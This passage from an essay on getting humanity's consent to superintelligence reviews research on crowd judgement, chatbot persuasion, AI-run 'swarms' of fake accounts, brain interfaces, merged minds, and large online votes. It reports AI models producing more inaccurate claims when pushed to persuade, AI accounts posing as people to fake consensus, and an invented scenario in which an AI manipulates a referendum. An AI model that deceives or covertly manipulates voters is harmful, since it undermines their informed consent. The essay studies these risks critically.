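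In the decentralised networks, the spread of answers fell by 43%, much as in Zurich, but individual errors fell by 23% and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. The average improved because people whose first answers were accurate tended to revise them less. Suppose one person correctly says 100 and another says 60. If the first moves a tenth of the way towards the second, and the second moves halfway towards the first, they end up at 96 and 80, and their average rises from 80 to 88. If the mistaken person is instead the one who moves less, the average falls to 72.

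In the centralised networks, the group became more accurate when the central person's first answer and the truth lay on the same side of the group's answer, and less accurate when they lay on opposite sides. *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) therefore identifies centralisation as the key network property for the accuracy of crowds. A head of state, a celebrity or a popular chatbot could be at the centre of a worldwide electorate, and popularity is poor evidence that any of them is right about superintelligence.

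Talking seems to help more than exchanging numbers. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked an audience of 5,180 people questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. After answering alone, people formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four questions. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers. When people had a second try at questions they had not discussed, their answers improved by less than 3%. In a smaller follow-up, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

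The discussions made people within a group more alike but made the groups more different from one another. In a large electorate, the added variety between groups outweighs the lost variety within them. If eight billion people talked in separate groups of five, and every group reached full agreement, the effective number of voters would still be 1.6 billion. If a tenth of voters copied one source, it would fall to 100. Families who agree over dinner are therefore a much smaller threat to a worldwide vote than one broadcast that everyone watches. But discussion may help less with questions about AI, because someone in a group of five may roughly remember the height of the Eiffel Tower, while nobody can remember whether superintelligence is controllable.

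Connections can also favour one side without making anyone more influential than anyone else. In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (2019), Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues designed a game in which two parties compete for votes and each player sees only some of the others' voting intentions. Players want their own party to win but also have a reason to avoid deadlock, so a player who thinks her side is losing may switch.

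An invented network shows how this can skew a vote. Six people start on each side. Each person sees three others and is seen by three others, and everyone then votes with the majority of those they see.

| Starting position | People | What each one sees | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | Two yes, one no | Yes |
| Yes | 1 | Three no | No |
| No | 4 | Two yes, one no | Yes |
| No | 2 | Three no | No |

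A tie becomes a win for yes by nine votes to three. The no side wastes much of its influence on people who already agree with it, as a party wastes votes when its supporters are packed into a few districts. In experiments with 2,520 people, Stewart and colleagues found the effect they had predicted. They also showed that a few zealots who never change their minds can skew the result if they occupy the right positions in the network. A social media company that chooses whose posts each user sees could create such a network without writing anything false, and perhaps without meaning to.

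The experiments' results differ partly because their networks differed and partly because accurate people were not always the most influential. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that a network's effect depends on how people's first answers are distributed. In an earlier mathematical model, presented in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), whether influence helped a crowd likewise depended on the crowd's initial accuracy and diversity.

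*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* argues that seeing other people's votes helps if everyone has first recorded an independent vote, and does harm if they have not. If the first two voters in a queue say yes, the third may suppress her doubts and agree, and the fourth then sees three yes votes that reflect only two people's judgement. In real campaigns, people rarely start by recording an independent opinion. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) models opinions during a campaign and finds that the final vote could hold more information when people mostly influenced their neighbours than when everyone mixed with everyone.

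### Chatbots as persuaders

AI systems can be at the center of the network for far more people than any broadcaster. ChatGPT's billion monthly users make up about an eighth of humanity. If all of them copied its answer on the ballot question, and it was no more accurate than they were, *r* would be 1/64 and eight billion votes would carry about as much information as 64 independent ones. Conversations with chatbots do change people's minds, though people don't simply copy the answers.

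The largest test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. Under a basic instruction to be persuasive, the models moved people by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which worries many commentators most, added less than half a point.

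The more persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move people by about 16 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. David Rand, one of the researchers, told *Science News* that a model that has to supply many facts eventually runs out of good ones, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine.

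When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, which suggests that someone could build an equally persuasive system that made fewer errors. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that the same instruction to use facts made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's GPT models substantially less persuasive.

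In December 2025, Lin and colleagues published a second set of experiments, on real elections and a real ballot measure. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, conversations with a chatbot shifted more than 2,300 Americans by two or three points towards Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and about a third of the shift remained a month later. The chatbots made mostly accurate claims, but those supporting right-leaning candidates made more false ones. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift exceeded ten points. Scientific American reports that only about 500 people took part in that test, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain. But people are plausibly easier to move on an unfamiliar proposal than on two candidates they have known for years. A vote on superintelligence would resemble the drugs proposal more than the presidential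 race.

AI also does better than skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points further. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. AI also raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

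The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When researchers made it write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Chatbots could change the result of a close referendum. Chen and colleagues found that talking to one raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Suppose a tenth of voters had one such conversation, all with chatbots arguing for the same side, and two-fifths of the effect lasted until polling day, roughly the share Hackenburg and colleagues found remained after a month. Support for that side would rise by 0.8 points (0.1 × 20 × 0.4), enough to have reversed both Austria's vote on the Zwentendorf reactor and Switzerland's on digital identity.

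The real effect could easily be smaller, because both sides would use chatbots and many people outside a paid survey would not spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a machine. Studies also disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found it 41–52% more persuasive than a written AI message. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which long chats and tailored messages did no better than one basic argument.

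### AI in ballot campaigns

A voter using a chatbot knows that it is a machine, but in online discussion she may not know when she is reading or talking to one. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public, and that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. In *Science* in January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned of "AI swarms", groups of AI-run accounts that keep consistent identities, coordinate with one another and create a false impression of consensus. If only 1% of accounts were fake and each posted 50 times as often as a real person, they would write about a third of all posts.

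Citizens' initiatives let people put a proposal on the ballot by collecting signatures. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) predicts that AI will make them cheaper and more frequent by drafting the law, organising the signature drive and personalising the campaign. Initiatives have worked as "safety valves" for public discontent, but he fears that AI could weaken the discussion and civic groups they depend on.

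He imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system with hidden funding finds public anger about immigration, drafts a proposal for mass deportation and collects the signatures in days. AI-run characters, including worried mothers and retired soldiers, then argue for it in local dialect across thousands of forums. A faked recording of a political leader endorses it, and the proposal passes with 58% of the vote.

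The story is invented, and the real cases are less clear. Altman cites a fabricated recording that circulated days before Slovakia's 2023 election, but says only that it may have swayed the result. He also sees a similar pattern in the 2016 Brexit vote, years before today's chatbots existed. He is more persuasive about the effort of collecting signatures. A signature drive has always been a rough test of whether many people care enough about a question to do that work. If AI removes most of it, organisers of a worldwide vote could no longer take a hundred million signatures as proof that so many people wanted the question asked.

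### When does influence spoil consent?

A person who has been persuaded can still give valid consent. If a surgeon argues hard for an operation and the patient agrees because his arguments are good, she has consented. If he lies about the risks, she has not understood what she is permitting, and if he threatens to stop treating her, she has not chosen freely. The number of minds a chatbot changes is therefore a poor test of whether it has undermined consent. It could change the minds of half the people who disagree with it by teaching them true and relevant facts, and their consent would still be valid.

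Social psychologists similarly distinguish informational influence, in which people treat others' opinions as evidence, from normative influence, in which they conform to avoid disapproval. Becker describes a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard in which people conformed significantly less when they exchanged opinions anonymously than when they could see each other. This is another reason to keep the ballot secret, since a voter can then agree with her village in public and vote against it in the booth. But secrecy doesn't protect against false information, which can affect her vote even when nobody is watching.

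Most of what chatbots did in these experiments was closer to argument than to pressure. But in the most persuasive settings they made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and a person who hears that many has no time to check them and may not know who chose them. One useful test is whether she would still accept the influence if she knew who was behind it and how it worked. A chatbot that argues accurately and discloses that it works for a campaign can pass this test, but software that poses as a retired soldier fails even if everything it posts is true, because readers count it as one more person who holds that opinion.

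A close result would put the whole electorate's consent in doubt. If 3.7 billion people voted and yes won with 50.4%, the win could be due to only about 15 million people who were deceived into switching from no to yes, even if the other 1.85 billion yes voters consented freely.

### Disclosure, briefings and delay

Vargiu and Nai suggest that campaigns should have to disclose when people are talking to an AI, and what its developers trained it to achieve. This would respect voters, who could then walk away, but it might not make the chatbots much less persuasive. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still swayed them. Disclosure also works only if campaigns obey the law. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so a covert campaign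 could run its own system without disclosing it or adding the watermarks that David Altman recommends for AI content.

Balanced briefings would do more for understanding. Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic persuasion works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Organisers could require an official assistant to present the best case for each side and have independent checkers review its claims. They could also limit its replies to about 50 words and make it pause between them, since those restrictions removed AI's advantage over expert debaters. But if every voter used the same assistant, its remaining errors would reach everybody. Randomly assigning voters to assistants written by different teams would keep one team's mistake from reaching the whole electorate. Discussing the issue in small groups afterwards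 would add some of the benefits that Navajas and colleagues found.

A month without campaigning before the vote would weaken the effect of a last-minute flood of messages, because persuasion fades. Around 60% of the persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had disappeared after a month. The pause would also give fact-checkers time to expose a fake recording. But it would weaken the effect of accurate arguments too, and nobody could stop eight billion people from talking to their own chatbots during it.

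The organisers could instead hold two votes several months apart and grant permission only if yes won both. If the first vote came before the main campaign, people would record an independent opinion in it, and they could then discuss the arguments before voting again. At $3 per voter, the second vote would add about $17 billion to the cost. Requiring yes to win twice would also make refusal more likely, and a campaign with enough money could repeat its conversations with voters before each vote.

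## What would change if human brains were linked directly?

A neighbour or a chatbot can influence a voter only through her eyes and ears, which gives her a moment to doubt what she reads or hears. A brain-to-brain interface would bypass the senses, though the few that exist carry much less information than a text message.

### How BrainNet works

Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018), in *BrainNet*, put three people in separate rooms and had them play a simplified version of the computer game Tetris together. Two "senders" could see the whole screen. The "receiver" could see the falling block but not the gap it had to fill, so she needed the senders to tell her whether to rotate it. Each game worked as follows:

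1. Each sender looks at one of two flickering lights. One flashes 17 times a second and means "rotate", and the other flashes 15 times a second and means "do not rotate".
2. Electrodes on the sender's scalp record the brain's electrical activity, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). A light that flashes 17 times a second produces a brain signal at the same frequency, so a computer only has to check which frequency is stronger. This takes up to 10 seconds.
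3. The computer sends each answer over the internet to a magnetic coil at the back of the receiver's head. A strong pulse makes her see a flash of light that isn't there, which means yes. A weak pulse has no visible effect, which means no. For safety, the two senders' pulses come eight seconds apart.
4. The receiver chooses by looking at one of two flickering lights herself.
5. The senders see what she has done while the block is still falling, and the steps repeat so that she can correct a mistake.

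The equipment detected which light a sender was looking at. It did not transmit anyone's thoughts, and the receiver knew what the flash meant only because the researchers had explained it beforehand.

Five groups of three people played 16 games each and made the right move 81.25% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also made one sender in each group unreliable, so that the receiver got the wrong answer from that person in 10 of the 16 games. Receivers increasingly followed the reliable sender over the session, helped by a screen that showed whose pulse was coming and by seeing the result of each game. The groups still performed worse than their reliable senders. The experiment shows that such a link can work, but with only 15 participants it provides little evidence of how well.

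### Pooling signals from several brains

Other researchers have combined people's brain signals without sending anything back into a brain. In 2011 Yijun Wang and Tzyy-Ping Jung analysed EEG from 20 people who were preparing to reach left or right. Their software identified the direction 66% of the time from one person's signals. A majority vote among the signals of five people raised this to 80%, and using all 20 people raised it to 95%. The Condorcet jury theorem predicts 78% for five independent voters who are each right 66% of the time, which is close to the result for five people's brain signals. The participants had done the task on different days and could not influence one another, and linking their brains during the task might have removed the advantage of that independence.

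In 2014 Riccardo Poli, Davide Valeriani and Caterina Cinel asked people whether two briefly displayed patterns matched. They used EEG and response times to estimate how likely each answer was to be right, and weighted the answers accordingly. Groups did better this way than under simple majority rule.

The same method would be risky in a referendum. In the pattern task, the researchers could check which signals went with correct answers, but nobody can do this for a question about superintelligence. A system that gave extra weight to confident voters would also favour people who had become more confident without becoming more accurate, as the students in the Zurich estimation experiment did.

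### How far is this from a shared vote?

Since BrainNet, engineers have made much more progress in reading signals from brains than in delivering them. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) cites two 2023 systems that turned brain signals into sentences at 62 and 78 words per minute. In late November 2026, Elon Musk's company Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage test of whether its brain implant is safe and effective. By then, more than 30 people had taken part in the company's studies, according to *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman). The experimental implant records brain activity linked to intended movements, and software turns that activity into computer commands.

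Devices that need no surgery offer fewer choices. *Scientists created a Doctor Octopus-inspired brain interface for controlling robotic arms* (Dolan, 2026) describes a system with four small vibrators strapped to the user's arms. Each vibrator stands for a command, which the user selects by concentrating on its buzzing. A choice among four options carries two bits of information, compared with BrainNet's one.

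Getting a thought into a second brain is harder than reading it from the first. Bentley (2026) points out in *Can your brain talk to others while asleep?* that computers can roughly work out what scene someone is imagining, but there is no way to transfer it to another person's brain. The table compares how long it would take to send the 14 words of the invented ballot question, assuming BrainNet spelled them out at five bits per character without errors.

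| Method | Where the message goes | Speed | Time for the ballot question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainNet, one sender | Brain to brain | One bit every 10 seconds | About 90 minutes |
| Speech-decoding systems (2023) | Brain to computer | 62–78 words per minute | 11–14 seconds |
| Ordinary speech | Mouth to ear | About 150 words per minute | 6 seconds |

BrainNet could already transmit a vote, since a yes or no is a single bit, but it is too slow to transmit the reasons behind one. A ten-hour spoken briefing contains about 90,000 words, which BrainNet would take more than ten months of continuous transmission to send. For now, talking is a better way to share a judgement about superintelligence with another person.

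### Consent to being connected

Faster links would raise problems that BrainNet mostly avoided by sending so little information. Hildt (2019), in *Multi-Person Brain-To-Brain Interfaces*, argues that senders and receivers should both give informed consent, which requires them to know what signals the equipment records and sends, and how this could affect their privacy and identity. She thinks this may be difficult to achieve. Senders can easily understand a system that detects only which light they are looking at, but equipment that recorded their brain activity more broadly could reveal things they never meant to send.

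Even simple equipment can reveal private information. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues fitted people with cheap EEG headsets made for computer games and showed them pictures, including some of banks and numbers. The brain responds slightly differently to familiar and unfamiliar items, so the researchers could guess private facts, such as which bank a person used, better than chance. An organiser could use the same method on voters by showing them party logos while they waited.

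Hildt also wants receivers to control what they receive, from whom and when, perhaps with something like the block button on social media. Other writers have proposed a right to mental integrity that would protect people's brains from harm. Hildt prefers consent because it would also let people refuse harmless signals they don't want.

A receiver may not know where a signal came from, which Hildt thinks would make individual decisions in a large network "very difficult if not almost impossible". Someone who changes her mind about superintelligence today can usually trace the change to an article or a conversation and judge whether to trust the source. If a network gave her a new desire or intention directly, it might feel like her own. In *Merging Minds* (2023), Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues call this problem "opaque ownership" because nobody can say whose idea it was. Their work is part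 of a University of Oxford project on collective minds, which also studies networks where a computer takes part in the thinking, including the question of who exactly is thinking or acting in such a network (Wellcome Centre for Ethics & Humanities, *Merging Minds*).

People could even act together without knowing it. Lyreskog and colleagues describe an experiment in which three monkeys jointly steered a marker with their brain signals. Each monkey controlled only two of the three directions of movement, so none could do the task alone. All three got a treat when the marker reached its target, but none knew the others existed. The philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of joint action requires each participant to intend that they act together, and the monkeys had no such intention. A similar network of people could reach a decision that none of its members knew they were making, so they could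 not have consented to it.

A brain link could influence people without their awareness even if it transferred no thoughts. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a patient, Sarah, who wears a band of electrodes that links her to her partner. Whenever she begins to doubt the relationship, he secretly uses a weak electric current to make her feel more attached and less willing to take risks. She thinks her feelings have changed by themselves. A company could do the same to a voter who was having doubts about superintelligence. The voter would still show the usual outward signs of consent, because she would be informed, sincere and under no threat. However, Zohny and Savulescu point out that this kind of abuse might be easier to prove than ordinary psychological control, since the law could require the equipment to record its use and warn the wearer of unauthorised stimulation.

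Finally, people can withdraw their consent only if they can disconnect. Sarah can take off her headband, but someone with an implant may need surgery. A person who had relied on a link for years might also no longer be able to remember certain things or make certain decisions without it, so she could be unable to leave in practice even if she had the right to.

### What would count as a vote?

If a worldwide referendum let people answer through a brain interface, its organisers could count a deliberate signal, an inclination the interface detected or a merged judgement from linked people.

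A deliberate brain signal is a new way of marking a ballot. BrainNet's senders chose which light to look at and watched a cursor move towards "Yes" or "No", so they could see what the computer was about to record. If voters could also confirm or correct the final answer, signalling their choice this way would be as much a vote as pressing a button. It could especially help people with paralysis. Neuralink's first participant with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, can type using only his brain signals. Someone like him could fill in a ballot alone instead of telling an assistant how he wants to vote.

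A detected inclination is different because the voter doesn't do anything. The system might find that her brain responds favorably to the idea of superintelligence and record a yes. This is more direct evidence than a digital stand-in could provide, since the equipment would measure her brain instead of predicting her answer from a model. But it would still not be consent, because people often decide not to follow their inclinations. A man on a diet may want cake and still refuse it, and a brain scan showing that he wants it would not justify serving it to him.

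People can still cancel an action after the brain signal that normally comes just before it. In a 2016 experiment by Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues, people played a game against a computer that tried to detect from their EEG when they were about to move, then signaled them to stop. They could cancel the movement if the stop signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before it began. A voting system that counted that earlier brain signal as a vote would record decisions that some voters were about to reverse.

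One philosophical objection to this argument, based on a view defended by Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander, is that consent is a state of mind and saying "I agree" merely tells other people about it. If so, a good enough scanner could detect consent without anyone having to ask. But it would have to detect a decision to waive one's right to object, which is different from liking a proposal or expecting to benefit from it. A voter may well not make that decision until she has to answer the question on the ballot.

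In a merged judgement, the network combines everyone's signals into one answer. Suppose three people's feelings about the ballot question measure +9, −2 and −2, where positive numbers favour yes. The average is about +1.7, so the network answers yes, although two of the three would vote no. Some people think strong feelings should count for more, but voters would at least need to know that they did. Lyreskog and colleagues warn that when software combines thousands of people's contributions, it may be that nobody understands how it reached the result and no member feels that they made the decision. They suggest that members could be responsible for what they intended the network to do or could foresee it doing. It would be odd to require less for consent, so people who could not foresee the answer would have authorised it only if they had knowingly agreed to accept whatever the network decided.

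### The end of the secret ballot?

A voting booth could not protect a voter from a vote buyer who could read her brain, because he could check afterwards how she had voted. Estonia's remedy of letting people vote again in private would not help if the buyer could test her memory of her last vote. To keep ballots secret, a country would have to stop people from reading voters' brains outside the polling station as well as inside it.

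Encryption would protect the vote only after the equipment had read it. The raw brain recording might also show hesitation, fear or a preference for the other side, and a government could keep it for years. The equipment should extract the yes or no on a device the voter controls and delete everything else. Hildt cites a proposed "right to brain privacy" that would protect people against illegitimate access to their brain data and careless leaks.

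Linked voters who exchanged judgements before voting would also find it hard to learn whom to trust while keeping their views private. BrainNet's receivers learned whom to trust because the equipment identified the sender of each pulse. A network that hid senders' names to protect them would prevent receivers from learning who was reliable, while one that showed the names would reveal everyone's views to everyone else. Permanent pseudonyms would partly solve this, although someone who followed a pseudonym for long enough might work out who was behind it.

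If people felt one another's answers while still deciding, their votes would also become more correlated. Disconnecting for a week before the vote might help a little, but they would keep the views they had already absorbed.

### How many voters are in a merged mind?

Nobody has merged two people's minds with technology, so how to count the votes of merged people is a philosophical question. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a range of cases, starting with ordinary couples who send each other messages. Couples in the middle of the range share some thoughts and emotions directly but remain two people. The "singular duo" at the far end is two bodies with a single psychology that has the memories and traits of both people.

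Counting the votes of partly merged couples seems fairly easy. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins whose heads and brains are joined, report seeing through each other's eyes and can each pinpoint where someone touches the other. They nonetheless have different tastes in food, and it would be strange to give them one vote between them. (It might be impossible to give them a secret ballot from each other.)

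Dividing a brain also doesn't create an extra voter. When surgeons cut the main connection between a patient's two hemispheres, each half can process information that the other lacks. Researchers once asked each hemisphere of a boy who had had this surgery what he wanted to be. One answered racing driver and the other draftsman. No country would give him two votes, because electoral rolls count living human beings, regardless of how unified their minds are.

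The singular duo is a harder case for this convention. Suppose four people in a group of ten merge completely, and the resulting mind votes no. Of the other six, four vote yes and two vote no. If officials count bodies, no wins by six to four. If they count minds, yes wins by four to three. Counting minds would penalise people for merging and might tempt a government to disconnect its supporters before an election. Counting bodies would let one mind cast four votes, and a mind that could take over more bodies would gain more votes.

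Lyreskog and colleagues suggest a test for responsibility that could also work for voting. If nobody could separate the members again, the merged mind would have to be treated as one individual. If separate people could re-emerge, they could be held responsible as members of a group. In the example, four people who could still separate would keep four votes, preferably after being asked individually. This rule fits a vote on superintelligence quite well, because each person could one day have a separate life to lose. It would be hard to apply if separation were possible only in theory or would cause serious injury.

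### Would earlier consent bind the merged mind?

Suppose Ana votes to allow superintelligence and Bo votes against it, and they later merge into one mind. If the merged mind inherits its members' decisions, it has both given and refused permission. If it inherits neither, it hasn't consented and someone has to ask it. A contract may survive a change of personality because other people have relied on it, but revocable permission seems to belong to whoever is affected now. The merged mind should therefore be able to change its answer.

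Consent to the merger itself is a harder problem. Ana could sign an advance directive, a document like a living will, requiring doctors to disconnect her if she lost certain values. But the merged mind might no longer hold those values and might refuse to be disconnected. Zohny and Savulescu compare this to a woman with Parkinson's disease who asks that treatment preserve her personality. Brain stimulation eases her tremor but makes her more impulsive, and she enjoys the new hobbies this brings. When doctors offer an adjustment that might restore her old self, she declines. Her earlier instructions conflict with her present wishes, and Zohny and Savulescu conclude that advance directives are poorly suited to settling such cases.

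They also consider a duo that separates for a few hours each week, and whose merged mind wants an antidepressant that one or both of the original people do not want. They see this as a conflict between three autonomies, which doctors would have to weigh. A referendum makes this harder, because officials would have to decide whether to hold the vote during those hours. If Ana and Bo both refuse superintelligence while separate, the merged mind's consent seems too weak to justify exposing them to it.

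Despite these puzzles, Zohny and Savulescu think medicine can handle most mergers with its existing focus on individual patients, provided that doctors can still identify whose interests are at stake. Lyreskog and colleagues, including both of them, had argued a year earlier that collective minds need new concepts of agency and responsibility. The two positions are compatible because a doctor can ask what would help the patient who came to the clinic, whereas an electoral official has to know in advance how many people are on the list.

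### The case for a hivemind society

*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by the philosophers Danaher and Petersen, argues that people should be open to merging on a much larger scale. They use "hivemind" broadly for any group whose members together form a further agent that matters morally, as some couples and companies arguably do already. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the group and have no separate moral value. Groups can approach this extreme by sharing beliefs and goals, by sharing experiences, or both.

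Their opening argument is that moral ideas have changed dramatically before. Many Europeans of the late 1700s accepted slavery, so people today should consider that their own attachment to individuals might also be mistaken. This is a good reason to listen to the case for hiveminds, but it gives no reason to accept it, since a society could also change its morals for the worse. Danaher and Petersen therefore add four claims about the benefits:

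- People value intimacy, and a merger would remove the last barriers to it.
- Groups solve problems that no individual can, and closer unity would help them solve more.
- People who no longer saw themselves as separate would have less reason to be selfish.
- A merged mind could still have a meaningful life, and might survive the deaths of its members' bodies.

The claim about problem-solving bears most directly on voting, and it is doubtful. Scientific teams and companies do achieve more than individuals, but their members can disagree and catch one another's mistakes. A society with a single judgement would lose this check. The claim about selfishness also has a gap, because a hivemind could be perfectly fair to its own members and ruthless towards everyone else.

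Danaher and Petersen answer several objections. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that each human body needs a single agent to choose among its conflicting motives, which makes individuals hard to do without. They reply that this need depends on present technology. Critics might also point to communist regimes that sacrificed millions of individuals to the group. Danaher and Petersen respond that those regimes were not trying to create a group mind, and that nobody should force people into one. *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2021) continued the debate, and Danaher again argued for merging.

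The objection about consent is harder to answer. One version compares joining a hivemind to selling oneself into slavery, which most people think nobody can validly consent to. Danaher and Petersen reply that a slave keeps a sense of self but loses her freedom. Members who kept their individuality should be free to leave, while those who lost it would be more like someone who chooses euthanasia. They argue that if a person can consent to die, she can also consent to losing her individuality. They sensibly recommend trying milder forms of union before an irreversible one. But a patient who chooses euthanasia usually already knows the suffering it will end, whereas nobody could know before joining a hivemind what it would be like, or whether they would still exist as an individual who could regret it.

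Danaher and Petersen accept that consent might stop mattering inside a complete hivemind, because it would contain no separate people to ask. If all of humanity merged, its answer on superintelligence would be unanimous. But merging everyone without coercion would require all eight billion people to agree. Some would almost certainly refuse, and the hivemind would still need their consent before exposing them to superintelligence.

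## What came of earlier attempts to ask very large numbers of people?

Nobody can merge minds yet, so anyone who wants humanity's answer has to ask people separately. No one has asked all eight billion people, but Facebook once put a question to more than a billion. Researchers, governments, the UN and AI companies have also asked people questions, and their attempts drew answers from as few as 73 people and as many as 2.3 million.

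### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information for advertising after they left the site. Users protested and the company backed down. Facebook (2009) then announced that users could vote on its policies, and that a result would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part. The company kept control over which products to launch and when, so users could not vote on whether it should build something.

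Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos recount in *A Democracy called Facebook?* that Facebook made 12 proposals over three years and held three votes. After the first vote, a proposal went to a ballot only if it attracted 7,000 comments.

| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 200 million | 900 million | 1.06 billion |
| Votes needed to bind Facebook | 60 million | 270 million | 318 million |
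| Votes cast | Over 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Turnout | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Result | 74% for the new policies | 87% against | 88% against |
| What Facebook did | Adopted them | Adopted them | Adopted them |

Facebook held three votes and adopted its own proposal each time, once with voters' support and twice when about seven in eight voters opposed it. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported the 2009 count, and Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* reported the June 2012 count.

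Under many quorum rules, a proposal fails if too few people vote. Under Facebook's rule, low turnout left the decision to Facebook, so everyone who didn't vote in effect supported the company. Blocking the last proposal would have required 475 times the actual turnout.

That proposal also abolished the votes. Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice-president, argued that the 7,000-comment trigger had rewarded "the quantity of comments over their quality", according to The Register (2012). He had a point, because the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had triggered the June vote with a website that helped people post comments. Many users pasted in identical text, though a rule that counts comments encourages this.

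The billion people who didn't vote hadn't necessarily accepted the changes. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, wrote that Facebook had made substantial efforts to inform users by email and in their news feeds. But Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from around the final vote and found many from people who had heard about it too late or had found Facebook's message in a spam folder. Voters also had to install an app. In a 2010 experiment on 61 million users, Facebook had shown that its messages could raise actual turnout in a US election, though by less than one percentage point. It did not use the same methods for its own ballots, but they would hardly have brought turnout to 30%.

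Facebook offered each user only one vote in a billion, but many users wanted to withhold their own consent. They posted declarations, often copied from other people, that Facebook did not have their permission to use their information. These posts had no legal effect, because people had accepted Facebook's terms by using the site.

Facebook did not bring the votes back. Before the June ballot, Schrage (2012), in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, had pointed out that regulators now held the company to account, including through a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The point had substance, because in 2019 the commission fined Facebook $5 billion for violating that settlement, a penalty that no user vote could have imposed.

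Facebook's turnout is a poor guide to turnout in a worldwide referendum on superintelligence. Two-thirds of eligible Indians voted in the 2024 election, which governments, parties and newspapers all treated as important. Facebook's vote better illustrates that a promise to obey the voters means little if the organiser can set a quorum nobody expects to reach.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew more participants than all of Facebook's votes combined. It showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups the car should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

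Participants found the site through news coverage or friends rather than through individual recruitment. After a session of 13 dilemmas, they could share a summary of their choices. The average visitor made about 17 decisions.

The site randomly varied the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were people or pets, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This let Awad and colleagues estimate how much each feature affected visitors' choices. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones.

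The countries fell into three broad groups. A "Western" group covered North America and much of Europe, an "Eastern" group included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a "Southern" group consisted mainly of Latin America, France and places with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern group. The Southern group had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets and a stronger preference for saving women. Visitors in more unequal countries showed a stronger preference for saving characters of high social status.

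The Moral Machine's large sample did not represent the world's population. Of the roughly 586,000 users whose details appear in *The Moral Machine experiment*, only 27% were women, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Only 130 countries had at least 100 respondents, while the largest national sample had 448,125. People without internet access could not take part. When Awad and colleagues adjusted the American answers to match the US population, nearly all the results kept the same direction and order. They still warned policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies want.

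### Why an answer to a dilemma is not consent

The Moral Machine did not let people say that a car should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of adding that option with about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. In a separate group that could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. Leaving out the equal option made the public seem to support sexist cars, which almost everyone appears to oppose.

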